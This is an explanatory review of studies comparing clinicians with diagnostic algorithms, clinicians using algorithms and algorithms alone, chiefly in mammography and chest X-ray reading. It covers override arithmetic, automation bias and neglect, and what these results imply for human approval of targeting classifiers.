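# Clinician with Algorithm versus Algorithm Alone: Diagnostic Accuracy and What It Implies for Supervising Targeting Classifiers

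## What is compared when clinicians work with algorithms

Medical software can examine a mammogram or a written case history and suggest a diagnosis. Usually a doctor sees the suggestion and makes the final decision. Researchers have often compared the accuracy of this arrangement with that of a doctor working without the software, but much less often with that of the software working alone. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiologists in a Swedish breast-screening trial detected 80.5% of cancers with an algorithm's help and 73.8% without it. But *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that a language model (an AI system that generates text) scored 92% on a set of diagnostic cases when working alone, while physicians who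 could consult the same model scored 76%.

Results like these matter to the debate over human control of weapons. Armed forces are developing targeting classifiers, software that labels objects or people in sensor data as military targets or not, and a common proposal for controlling this software is to have a person approve each strike. If that person makes the decision less accurate, the safeguard may cause deaths. Ryseff (2024), in *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams*, describes a dilemma in which the US Defense Department would have to let AI systems act without human oversight or cede an advantage to less scrupulous adversaries. Ryseff names no clinical study. The legal scholar Orly Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, does argue from medicine. Lobel points to software that diagnoses some cancers more accurately than doctors and concludes that laws requiring a human final decision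 can do harm, but mentions weapons only in passing. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, treat lethal drones and cancer diagnostics as one regulatory problem and warn that a carelessly designed pairing can combine the worst of human and machine.

Not everyone accepts accuracy as the test for autonomous weapons. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, oppose these weapons even if they follow the rules on the conduct of hostilities better than soldiers do. For those who do accept accuracy as the test, medicine is a useful source of evidence because a biopsy or a few years of follow-up can often show which diagnosis was correct. How far the medical results apply to targeting depends first on what each study compared.

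### Augmentation and synergy

Three conditions recur in this research. The clinician alone decides without seeing any output from the algorithm. With the algorithm alone, the output is the final decision and no person can change it. In the team, a person sees the output and then decides. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields, and a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. On average, teams of a person and an algorithm did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two performed better alone.

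Vaccaro and colleagues use "augmentation" to mean that the team does better than the person alone, and "synergy" to mean that it does better than both the person alone and the algorithm alone.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 chest X-rays with known diagnoses. Its radiologists get 800 right on their own, the algorithm alone gets 900 right, and radiologists who see the algorithm's output get 860 right. This is augmentation, because the radiologists get 60 more right with the algorithm than without it, but it is not synergy, because accepting every output unchanged would have added another 40. If the radiologists got 920 right with the algorithm, the hospital would have both. A hospital that never tested the algorithm alone would see only the rise from 800 to 860 and would reasonably think the purchase was a success.

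The two results at the start of this section therefore conflict less than they seem to. Gommers and colleagues tested augmentation by comparing radiologists who had an algorithm with radiologists who did not. Goh and colleagues also ran the language model by itself, and the disappointing figure comes from that comparison. The Swedish trial does not show whether the algorithm alone would have done better or worse than the radiologists it assisted.

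Assistance can also make people less accurate than they were without it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this impairment, and reserves the term automation for cases where the algorithm should replace the person. A team that shows augmentation without synergy raises the question of automation, but only on the measure the researchers chose from the several available.

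### Measures of accuracy and the right answer

The share of all cases decided correctly is a poor measure when disease is rare. If ten of 1,000 women at a screening clinic have cancer, software that cleared everyone would be right 99% of the time but miss all ten cancers. Researchers therefore report sensitivity, the share of true cases that a reader flags, and specificity, the share of non-cases that a reader clears. A reader with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98.5% would find eight of the ten cancers and recall about fifteen of the 990 women without cancer.

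Sensitivity and specificity trade off against each other. Many diagnostic algorithms produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a case is flagged. A lower threshold catches more cancers but also recalls more healthy women. Comparing an algorithm with a radiologist on sensitivity alone is therefore unfair unless their specificities match. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* set the threshold so that the algorithm's specificity equalled the first radiologist's 97.6%. Their sensitivities were then almost the same, at 68.3% for the algorithm and 68.6% for the radiologist.

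Without that kind of matching, which one performs better can depend on the measure. *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, a review of lung screening by CT scan, covers all three conditions. Across studies, the algorithm alone had the highest sensitivity (58% to 100%) and the lowest specificity (62% to 82%), while radiologists using an algorithm had a sensitivity of 71% to 99% and a specificity of 74% to 97%. Whether the radiologists with the algorithm did better than the algorithm alone depends on how many unnecessary follow-ups one would accept to catch one more cancer.

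AUC avoids the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, gives the example of a mammography study in which an algorithm's help raised the radiologists' AUC from 0.87 to 0.89, their sensitivity from 83% to 86% and their specificity from 77% to 79%. The weakness of AUC is that a clinic must eventually pick a threshold, and a badly placed one produces bad decisions even when the ranking is good.

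Each of these numbers depends on a reference standard, which is whatever the study counts as the right answer, such as a biopsy, later follow-up or an expert panel's judgment. The choice of standard can determine whether a result counts as correct. The Norwegian data included 305 interval cancers, which are tumours found between screening rounds after radiologists had seen nothing at the screening. The algorithm had given 122 of them its highest score. If the researchers had used the radiologists' original opinion as the reference standard, those 122 scores would have counted as false alarms. Follow-up takes time, though. Gommers and colleagues had to count cancers that appeared up to two years after a woman's last scheduled screening, which is partly why their trial enrolled its last participant in December 2022 but didn't report its sensitivity figures until 2026.

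### Stored cases and live patients

In a reader study, researchers collect stored cases with known outcomes and have clinicians diagnose them with and without the algorithm. No patient's treatment depends on these diagnoses. Running the algorithm alone on the same cases takes almost no extra effort, so researchers can easily compare all three conditions in one study.

Tests on stored sets are less realistic than clinical practice. Researchers often enrich the sets with disease, because a natural sample would contain too few cancers for useful measurement. The Norwegian set held 1,254 cancers among 13,896 examinations, about 9%, compared with well under 1% in ordinary screening. Readers in a test session also know that their mistakes will not harm anyone. *ESR Essentials* reports that in reader studies of standard digital mammography, algorithms had a pooled AUC of 0.87 against 0.81 for the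 human readers. But the two performed about equally when researchers compared algorithms with the verdicts radiologists had given at the time in real screening programmes. One plausible explanation is that radiologists read worse in a test session than at work, though differences in the cases could account for some of the gap.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested an algorithm in clinical use. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with the algorithm's support or to standard reading by two radiologists. There was no third group in which the algorithm decided alone. Such a group would have left tens of thousands of women with a result that no doctor could correct, and an ethics committee would be very unlikely to approve that. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that augmentation is a sensible thing to measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. However, a trial without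 an algorithm-only group cannot show whether there is synergy.

One study design partly avoids this problem by recording the algorithm's own result for patients in live screening while leaving the final decision to people. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes such a study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the algorithm's result and the algorithm served as an independent third reader. A high enough score from the algorithm sent the examination to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

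A study can be randomised without involving patients currently receiving care. Goh and colleagues randomised physicians, but the cases were written summaries of past patients, so the researchers could run the model alone without putting anyone at risk.

There is little evidence comparing clinicians who use AI with AI alone. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pools 23 studies and found that clinicians' sensitivity was 66% without AI and 79% with it, though the overall gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. That comparison measures only how AI assistance changes clinicians' performance. In skin cancer, the review *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* identified only four studies in clinical settings. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered 1,955 measured effects from experiments with generative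 AI across many fields, but only 171 of them, under 9%, came with a measurement of the AI alone. They caution that the experiments behind those 171 may differ systematically from the rest.

### The override arithmetic

When a study does measure the algorithm alone, simple algebra shows how well the person must do to improve on it. Let A be the algorithm's accuracy, the share of cases in which its output is right. Let c be the share of wrong outputs that the person changes to the right answer (rightful overrides), and w the share of right outputs that the person changes to a wrong answer (wrongful overrides).

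The team then ends up right in two situations: the algorithm was right and the person left it alone, or the algorithm was wrong and the person repaired it. Adding them gives

team accuracy = A(1 − w) + (1 − A)c

Subtracting A leaves (1 − A)c − Aw, the difference the person makes to accuracy. The team is more accurate than the algorithm alone only if (1 − A)c exceeds Aw, meaning that the person corrects more errors than they introduce.

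If an algorithm is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, a clinician who catches 40% of its 100 errors corrects 40. If the same clinician wrongly overrides 5% of the 900 correct outputs, that introduces 45 new errors, and the team's accuracy is 89.5%, slightly worse than the 90% of the algorithm alone. At a wrongful override rate of 3%, the clinician introduces 27 errors and the team's accuracy is 91.3%. In this example, a difference of two percentage points in that rate, which would be hard to notice in daily work, determines whether the clinician improves accuracy.

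If the algorithm's accuracy rises to 98% and the clinician's skill at catching errors stays the same, only 20 errors remain, and the clinician corrects eight of them. The clinician could also spoil any of the 980 correct outputs, so w must stay below about 0.8% for the clinician to improve on the algorithm alone.

| Algorithm's accuracy (A) | Errors per 1,000 cases | Errors repaired at c = 40% | Value of w at which the gain disappears |
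|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 80 | 10% |
| 90% | 100 | 40 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 50 | 20 | 2.1% |
| 98% | 20 | 8 | 0.8% |
| 99% | 10 | 4 | 0.4% |

The more accurate an algorithm is, the less room its supervisor has for error. If the algorithm is 98% accurate, even a supervisor who catches every error does net harm by wrongly overriding more than about 2% of the correct outputs. Telling supervisors to be more sceptical does not easily fix this, because there are 49 correct outputs for every wrong one. If they doubt outputs indiscriminately, nearly all the outputs they doubt will be correct.

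People can wrongly override a model often enough to end up less accurate than the model alone. In a lie-detection experiment, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who saw the predictions of a model that was 90% accurate were only 76% accurate themselves. The formula implies that they overrode between about 16% of the model's correct predictions, if they caught none of its errors, and about 27%, if they caught all of them.

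This may be partly because people hold on to their first opinion. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out a scheme for experiments in which people give an answer before they see the algorithm's. Keeping a wrong initial answer despite correct advice is called "incorrect self-reliance", which amounts to a wrongful override. Keeping a correct initial answer despite wrong advice is a rightful override. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that, across ten datasets in which the algorithm was right 77% of the time, people seldom changed their minds when correct advice contradicted them.

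The table holds c at 40% throughout, but in practice c may vary. If a better algorithm's remaining errors are the cases people also find hard, c falls as A rises, and the supervisor's margin shrinks faster than in the table. If they are oddities that any trained person would spot, c rises. Developers have some influence over this. Ryseff gives the example of software for finding improvised explosive devices, where a model that detects fewer devices in total, but specifically the ones soldiers would miss, is more useful to the team than a model that excels at the obvious ones. Such a model has a lower A, but a soldier can easily correct its errors.

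The formula also counts every error alike, which is wrong for rare conditions. Applying it twice fixes this, with A replaced by sensitivity for people who have the condition and by specificity for those who don't. If an algorithm has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98.5%, and a radiologist catches 40% of its errors of either kind, the team finds fewer cancers than the algorithm alone once the radiologist dismisses more than 10% of its correct flags. The team recalls more healthy women than the algorithm alone once the radiologist overrides more than 0.6% of its correct all-clears.

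## Computer-aided detection in mammography

Detection software for mammograms is older than the algorithms described so far. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved ImageChecker, a computer-aided detection (CAD) program that marks suspicious spots on the image for a radiologist to look at. CAD software did well in early tests, and within ten years most American clinics were using it. When researchers later checked radiologists' decisions against cancer registries, they found little or no benefit from using it.

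### How marking software works

The radiologist first reads the mammogram unaided, then turns on the software's marks, checks whether any fall on something overlooked, and revises the first opinion if necessary. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues describe this procedure in *Computer Aided Detection* and stress that the marks serve only to draw attention. The radiologist still has to judge whether a marked spot looks malignant. The product label also warned users not to drop a suspicion just because the software had left the spot unmarked. If radiologists followed this warning, the software could add recalls but never remove one, so it should not have caused anyone to miss a cancer.

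The designers accepted many false marks so that the software would miss few cancers. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, cite early evaluations in which ImageChecker marked about 90% of cancers and placed an average of two marks on each woman's images. Screening finds four or five cancers per 1,000 women, so at that rate a radiologist sees roughly 500 false marks for every cancer the software marks.

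Most of those cancers are ones the radiologist would have found anyway. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) calculate that, at best, the software reveals one otherwise missed cancer per 1,000 women, and that the radiologist has to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to benefit from it. A press release from the US National Institutes of Health, *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007), gives about 2,000 false marks for every real cancer marked. That figure fits a count of otherwise missed cancers better than a count of all marked cancers.

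Software like this could not have worked as a standalone reader. In a test reported in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, it put at least one mark on 73 of the 89 mammograms without cancer. A clinic that recalled every woman with a mark would have recalled 82% of the healthy women in that test, whereas English screening centres recall about 4% of the women they screen.

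### Early tests and insurance payment

The evidence behind the FDA's approval concerned the software's marks more than radiologists' decisions. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) explains that Warren Burhenne and colleagues checked whether the software had marked each cancer and how many radiologists, working without it, had thought the same cancer worth acting on. Cancers that the software marked and radiologists passed over were a potential gain, but to achieve it a radiologist would have to pick out the right mark from all the false ones.

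Other researchers asked radiologists to record a decision, look at the software's marks and immediately record a second decision. The highest estimates of the gain in sensitivity were about 20%. But this design favours the software. A radiologist who never withdraws a recall cannot find fewer cancers at the second look, and one who knows that the marks will follow may be less careful at the first.

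Tests on stored cases also gave encouraging results. In *Comparison of standard and double reading*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 interval cancers. With the computer's marks, they identified 42% of the cancers, up from 32%, and recalled 24% of the women without cancer, up from 17%. This trade-off looks worse in ordinary screening than in the test set, where a quarter of the cases were cancers. In ordinary screening, perhaps five women in 1,000 have cancer, so the same changes would produce about 140 extra false recalls for each extra cancer found. This projection is rough because interval cancers are unusually hard to see.

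Payment seems to have done more than evidence to spread computer-aided detection (CAD). Lehman and colleagues report that in 2001 American radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, increased its payment for CAD, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. By 2015 Medicare was paying roughly $7 per examination and many private insurers more than $20, for a total of over $400 million a year.

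### The first large studies of American clinics

In 2007, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published the first large study of the software in everyday use, by Joshua Fenton and colleagues. They analysed 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in Colorado, New Hampshire and Washington State between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities introduced the software during that time, so the researchers could compare those seven before and after they adopted it, and also with the other 36.

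After the seven facilities began using the software, their specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. According to the NIH release, recalls rose by 32% and biopsies by 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but there were too few cancers to distinguish this from chance. Across all 43 facilities, the AUC was 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without it. Fenton's team estimated that for each additional woman diagnosed because of the software, 156 women were recalled unnecessarily and 14 had an unnecessary biopsy. The recall figure is close to the 140 projected above from the test set, which suggests that the problem could have been foreseen from the early tests.

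The study did not assign facilities to the software at random, and the seven that adopted it had used it for an average of only 18 months, so their radiologists may still have been learning to use it. Yee's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* reports on a study from the following year that challenged the conclusion, finding higher sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls.

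Fenton's team published a larger study in 2011, covering 684,956 women and more than 1.6 million film mammograms from 90 facilities between 1998 and 2006 (MDedge, *CAD software does not improve mammogram accuracy*). Yee (2011), in *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*, reports that specificity was again lower with the software and that sensitivity for invasive cancer was about the same with or without it. The review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* adds that the invasive tumours found with the software were no smaller and no less advanced, which suggests that it was not catching cancers earlier.

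### CADET II and the second reader

A British trial, CADET II, had a more favourable result. European guidelines call for two radiologists to read each mammogram independently (Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues, *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, 2012). Fiona Gilbert and colleagues tested whether the software could replace one of the two. They randomly assigned 31,057 women at three English centres to double reading, to a single reader with the software, or to both, in a ratio of 1:1:28 (*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, 2008). The great majority of women therefore had the same films read by both methods.

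In that large group, double reading detected 199 of 227 cancers, and the single reader with the software detected 198. Their recall rates were 3.4% and 3.9%, respectively, a small but statistically significant difference. Gilbert's team concluded that the software could be an alternative to a second reader.

This contradicts Fenton's results less directly than it seems to. Fenton compared radiologists with and without the software, whereas Gilbert compared one reader using the software with two readers. CADET II had no group in which a single reader worked without the software, so it did not measure augmentation directly. The near-equal result could mean that the software helped about as much as a second reader, or that the second reader added little at these three centres. The trial's premise was that two readers find more small cancers than one. If that held at the three centres, the British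 readers did gain something from the software.

Differences in reading practice may explain why the Americans gained less. The experienced British readers in *CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008) each read at least 5,000 mammograms a year. At the American facilities that adopted the software, radiologists who read 2,000 or fewer a year read about half of the mammograms. People with less practice may find it harder to dismiss false marks. American radiologists were also recalling about 10% of women before they had the software, nearly three times the English rate. They were therefore already recalling many women with faint signs, so the marks could add less. Both explanations fit the numbers, but no study has tested either.

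The studies also differed in design. CADET II applied both methods to the same women's films, so differences between patients cannot explain its result, but they could explain part of Fenton's. The two studies agree on false alarms, since in both, the method with the software recalled more women than the one without it.

### The same radiologists with and without the software

Lehman and colleagues tried to address the main objections to Fenton's work. They studied digital mammograms, which had replaced film, from a later period, 2003 to 2009, when radiologists had more experience with the software. Their sample covered 625,625 examinations of 323,973 women, read by 271 radiologists, and included 3,159 cancers.

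Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations either way. Only the detection rate for ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts, was higher with the software, at 1.2 per 1,000 examinations compared with 0.9 without it. Excluding each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results, so inexperience does not explain the lack of benefit. Unlike Fenton, Lehman's team found no rise in recalls. Radiologists may have learned to dismiss the software's false marks without getting better at recognizing the true ones.

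An average over 271 radiologists could still be biased if weaker radiologists were more likely to work at clinics with the software. Lehman's team therefore looked separately at 107 radiologists who had read mammograms with and without the software, some because they worked at more than one site. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with the software and 89.6% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of detecting a cancer were about half as high with the software (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97).

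That figure is striking but uncertain. The 107 radiologists read only 45,990 examinations without the software. At the study's overall cancer rate, those would include about 225 cancers, so the gap of six percentage points is roughly 14 tumours. The upper end of the confidence interval almost reaches 1, which would mean no difference. The researchers urge caution about this subgroup and could not rule out that clinics used the software more often for difficult cases. The finding that the software did not help rests on much more data than the finding that it did harm.

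Fenton's and Lehman's studies therefore show that augmentation can appear in tests but not in practice. *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* (The Hospitalist, 2015) reports that Fenton, commenting on Lehman's results, called for Medicare to stop paying for CAD.

### Missing and misplaced marks

None of this explains how a program that can only add marks could make a radiologist miss a cancer. To find out, Eugenio Alberdi, Andrey Povyakalo, Lorenzo Strigini and Peter Ayton of City University London studied the cases where the software was wrong.

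They began with data from an earlier British trial in which 50 readers, some radiologists and some other trained staff, read 180 cases twice, once with ImageChecker's marks and once without. The trial had found no significant effect on average sensitivity or specificity, but it contained few cancers that the software had missed. So in 2004 the group put together a new set of 60 cases with 30 cancers. ImageChecker had missed 20 of these, either leaving no marks at all or marking only the wrong place. Twenty readers from the earlier trial read the set with the marks. They found only 52% of the cancers, so the group recruited 19 other readers to read the same cases without the software. These readers found 68%.

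Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Without them, the results were as follows.

| What the software had done | Number of cancers | Found by readers with the software | Found by readers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other places | 9 | 55% | 67% |
| Placed no marks at all | 5 | 33% | 54% |

The gap is widest where the software placed no marks. But the readers with the software also did somewhat worse on cancers it had marked correctly, although that difference was not statistically significant. Alberdi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not assign readers to the two groups at random, and the group with the software may have been less inclined to recall patients in general. Its specificity was also higher, at 90% against 86%. A general difference of about nine percentage points between the groups would explain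 most of the gap for misplaced marks but less than half of the gap for missing ones. The evidence that missing marks mislead readers is therefore stronger than the evidence that misplaced marks do, although it comes from five cancers in this study.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Patient Care's *mammograms meaning radiologists reign over computer* reports a study in which radiologists found 37.4% of the cancers the software had not marked when they worked without it, and 30.1% when they used it. For marked cancers the figures were almost equal, at 82.7% and 83.1%.

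A missing mark was reasonable evidence that a woman was healthy. In each 60-case set of the earlier trial, the software left between 6 and 11 healthy women's mammograms unmarked but only one or two of the cancers. Because the software marked so many harmless spots, the lack of a mark could be more informative than a mark. Relying on a missing mark becomes a problem when a reader notices something ambiguous and dismisses it because the software did not mark it. The reader is then using the software as a diagnostic aid, which it was never designed to be.

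The label's warning may not prevent this. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers who expect to see the marks later may be more willing to decide against a recall at the first look. If the software then fails to mark a cancer, that decision stands. The patient misses a diagnosis because of the software, even though the reader followed the rules and never withdrew a recall. Experience may not help much either, since readers also learn from it that the software is usually right about the cancers it targets. In the 2004 experiment, some readers did not notice that the software was missing far more cancers than before. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, five thought its marks had been more useful than in the earlier trial. Studies of newer algorithms have found similar automation bias.

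### Helping weaker readers and hindering stronger ones

If marks help readers with some cancers and their absence hurts with others, the two effects can cancel out in the average. To check whether this had happened in the earlier trial, Alberdi and colleagues used the readers' written reports to record every spot each reader had noted. A correct mark raised the chance that a reader would judge a cancerous spot suspicious by 2.0 percentage points. Where the software had left the cancer unmarked or labelled it wrongly, the chance fell by 3.7 points. False marks had a larger effect than correct ones, raising the chance that a reader would judge a harmless spot suspicious by 4.9 points. The marks therefore did influence readers, although the flat average might suggest that readers had ignored them.

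The reports also showed that some decisions were correct only by luck. In about 13.5% of the recalls of women with cancer, the reader had picked out the wrong spot. This happened equally often with and without the software.

Povyakalo and colleagues then examined which readers the software helped and which it hurt. They measured a reader's skill without the software as sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is zero for someone who recalls women at random and 1 for someone who makes no errors. They measured a cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without the software. For the 44 less skilled readers, the software raised sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points. For the six most skilled readers, it lowered sensitivity on the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points, from about 40%.

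The second result needs care because it rests on about 90 decisions and the researchers chose the dividing lines after looking at the data. Also, six people picked for having the best scores in one session are likely to do a little worse in another, with or without software. Povyakalo and colleagues reply that skill on their measure was only weakly related to sensitivity, so this effect should be small. The 2008 analysis offers some further support, because it avoided this problem by measuring skill across both sessions. It also found that the best 10% to 20% of readers did worse with the software, in this case on moderately difficult cancers that the software had marked correctly. One possible reason is that they had learned from seeing so many false marks to discount a mark on a doubtful spot.

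The software also did worse on the cancers where radiologists needed help. It correctly marked 36 of the 40 cancers in the trial that radiologists had caught at the original screening, but only 9 of the 20 interval cancers they had missed. Ryseff's hypothetical bomb detector, by contrast, finds the devices soldiers would miss.

### Why these studies cannot test for synergy

Marking software made no decisions that researchers could score. Treating every mark as a recall would be of little use for comparing the software with radiologists, because no clinic would have considered running a screening programme on the marks alone. That rule would recall most healthy women, so radiologists would have higher specificity. The rule might have higher sensitivity, since ImageChecker marked about 90% of cancers in early evaluations, while Lehman's radiologists found 85% with the software's help. Newer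 mammography programs, which learn from large collections of images, can give each examination a single score, so researchers can compare them with radiologists directly, as in the Norwegian study.

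## How radiologists weigh an algorithm's prediction against their own reading

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) compared the accuracy of 227 professional radiologists on chest X-rays with that of an algorithm that gives a probability for each condition. The algorithm was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. The paper also estimates how much weight the radiologists gave to the predictions, which helps explain why.

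### The chest X-ray experiment

The cases came from the records of 324 past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system. Radiologists always saw the chest X-ray. The researchers independently varied whether the radiologists also saw the clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results) and predictions from CheXpert, an algorithm that Stanford researchers had trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. CheXpert uses only the image, so the history contained information the algorithm lacked.

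The radiologists moved a slider to show how probable they thought each condition was, instead of writing a report. For each condition they had not ruled out, they also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The slider shows how far a prediction changed a radiologist's estimate, even when the recommendation stayed the same.

Most of the participants (159) read 60 patients' cases once each: 15 with the X-ray only, 15 with the history added, 15 with the predictions added and 15 with both. Another 33, from a hospital group in Vietnam, read 60 cases in all four ways, in sessions at least two weeks apart so they would forget the earlier readings. The remaining 35 read 50 cases without the predictions and then again with them. These two smaller groups are especially useful because they show how the same radiologist assessed the same patient with and without the algorithm.

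Before starting, participants saw CheXpert's performance figures and 50 example X-rays with its output, and had to answer questions about the tool correctly. They seem to have performed about as well as they would have in a clinic. On the two main findings, they disagreed with the reference standard in about 19% of cases, the same share as the radiologists who originally read the X-rays for the patients' care.

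The reference standard was a panel of five chest specialists at Mount Sinai in New York, who read every case with its clinical history. A condition counted as present if the specialists' probabilities for it averaged above 50%. The main results concern two broad findings, airspace opacity (a patch of lung that looks whiter than it should) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (something wrong with the heart or the centre of the chest).

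### Where the predictions helped and where they hurt

CheXpert had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. The researchers calculated that a hypothetical reader who combined a radiologist's opinion with the algorithm's prediction in the best possible way would have an AUC of 0.88, higher than that of 86% of the radiologists. The gain over the algorithm alone is modest, but it shows that the radiologists had some information the algorithm lacked.

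Real radiologists did not achieve this gain. Seeing the predictions narrowed the average gap between their probabilities and CheXpert's by about 18%, but their average error, the distance between their probability and the panel's verdict, stayed at about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also took about 4% longer when they had the predictions. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

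As with the mammography marks, gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out. Radiologists became more accurate when they saw a CheXpert prediction close to zero, which indicated high confidence that a condition was absent, and less accurate when the prediction was in the middle of the range. Predictions also helped radiologists who had been unsure beforehand and hurt those who had been confident that the condition was absent.

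Combining radiologists with the algorithm produced no synergy for predictions near zero or in the middle. Near zero, the algorithm alone was more accurate than radiologists who saw its output. In the middle, radiologists who did not see the output were more accurate than both the algorithm and the radiologists who did see it.

A person who used information correctly would never do worse on average for having more of it, because they could ignore a useless prediction. Radiologists who became less accurate when shown the algorithm's predictions must therefore have been making some systematic mistake.

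### The weight on the algorithm and the weight on one's own opinion

To find the mistake, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who follows the rules of probability. The comparison uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, so its log-odds are about −2.2. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 90% has log-odds of about +2.2.

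On the log-odds scale, new evidence adds to or subtracts from a radiologist's existing estimate. Suppose an algorithm makes a particular prediction nine times as often for patients who have a condition as for those who don't. That prediction should multiply the odds of the condition by nine, which adds 2.2 to the log-odds. A radiologist who started at 10% and used the prediction correctly would end at 50%.

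The researchers described the radiologists' actual behaviour with a formula that the economist David Grether developed to study mistakes in probability judgements:

reported log-odds = b × (evidence from the algorithm) + d × (own log-odds)

The radiologist's own log-odds represent their opinion before seeing the prediction. The weight on the algorithm's evidence is b, and the weight on that earlier opinion is d. For the ideal reader, both equal 1. A reader shows automation bias if b is greater than d, and automation neglect if b is smaller.

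The estimates were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, which is automation neglect. With b at 0.26, evidence from the algorithm that should multiply the odds by nine multiplies them by only about 1.8. With d at 0.88, radiologists also discount their own opinion a little, treating an initial probability of 10% as about 13%.

In a survey after the experiment, only 16% of participants called the algorithm inaccurate, so distrust of the software does not seem to be the main reason they gave it little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found a similar under-response among people checking facts with an AI system's help, and traced it to overconfidence in their own judgement rather than doubts about the AI. In another experiment, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people gave AI recommendations more weight when they believed the AI was accurate and less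 when they were confident in their own opinion, which suggests that both can matter.

Automation neglect can keep a radiologist from benefiting from good advice, but by itself it cannot make advice harmful. Take a radiologist with d = 1 and b = 0.26 who starts at 10% and receives evidence whose correct value is +2.2. The ideal reader moves to 50%, while this radiologist moves only to about 16%. If the threshold for ordering follow-up is 15%, both order it. If it is 30%, only the ideal reader does, and the radiologist makes the same decision as without the algorithm. Because the radiologist's estimate always ends up between the starting point and the ideal reader's estimate, the ideal reader would also change any decision that the algorithm changes.

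A reader with automation bias (b above 1) can go past the correct answer and cross a threshold that the ideal reader would not.

The argument requires d to be exactly 1. With d at 0.88, seeing a prediction pulls the radiologist's own opinion slightly towards even odds, which could occasionally do harm. Agarwal and colleagues treat 0.88 as close enough to 1 for the argument to be a useful guide. Automation neglect would then explain why the radiologists gained so little from good predictions, but not why other predictions made them worse.

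### Counting the same evidence twice

The algorithm's prediction is based on the same X-ray the radiologist reads, so it partly reflects information the radiologist has already seen. Agarwal and colleagues call it signal dependence neglect when radiologists treat the prediction as if it were independent evidence.

A radiologist might notice a faint shadow on an X-ray, decide that it is probably harmless, and put the probability of disease at 10%. The algorithm picks up the same shadow and gives a middling prediction. Among patients in general, that prediction is nine times as common in those with the disease as in those without it, so someone who had not seen the X-ray should add 2.2 to their log-odds of disease. But the radiologist has already taken the shadow into account. If the algorithm usually gives a higher prediction when a shadow like this is dangerous, a middling one is mildly reassuring,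 and the correct adjustment to the radiologist's log-odds might be −0.3.

The formula then gives 0.26 × 2.2 + 0.88 × (−2.2), or about −1.36, a probability of about 20%. The correct answer is −2.2 − 0.3 = −2.5, or about 8%, so a radiologist who was nearly right has moved in the wrong direction. The table shows what readers who make different mistakes would conclude in this invented case.

| Reader, starting at 10% | Value given to the prediction | b | d | Final probability |
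|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal reader | −0.3 | 1 | 1 | 8% |
| Automation neglect only | −0.3 | 0.26 | 1 | 9% |
| Signal dependence neglect only | +2.2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Both, with the estimated weights | +2.2 | 0.26 | 0.88 | 20% |

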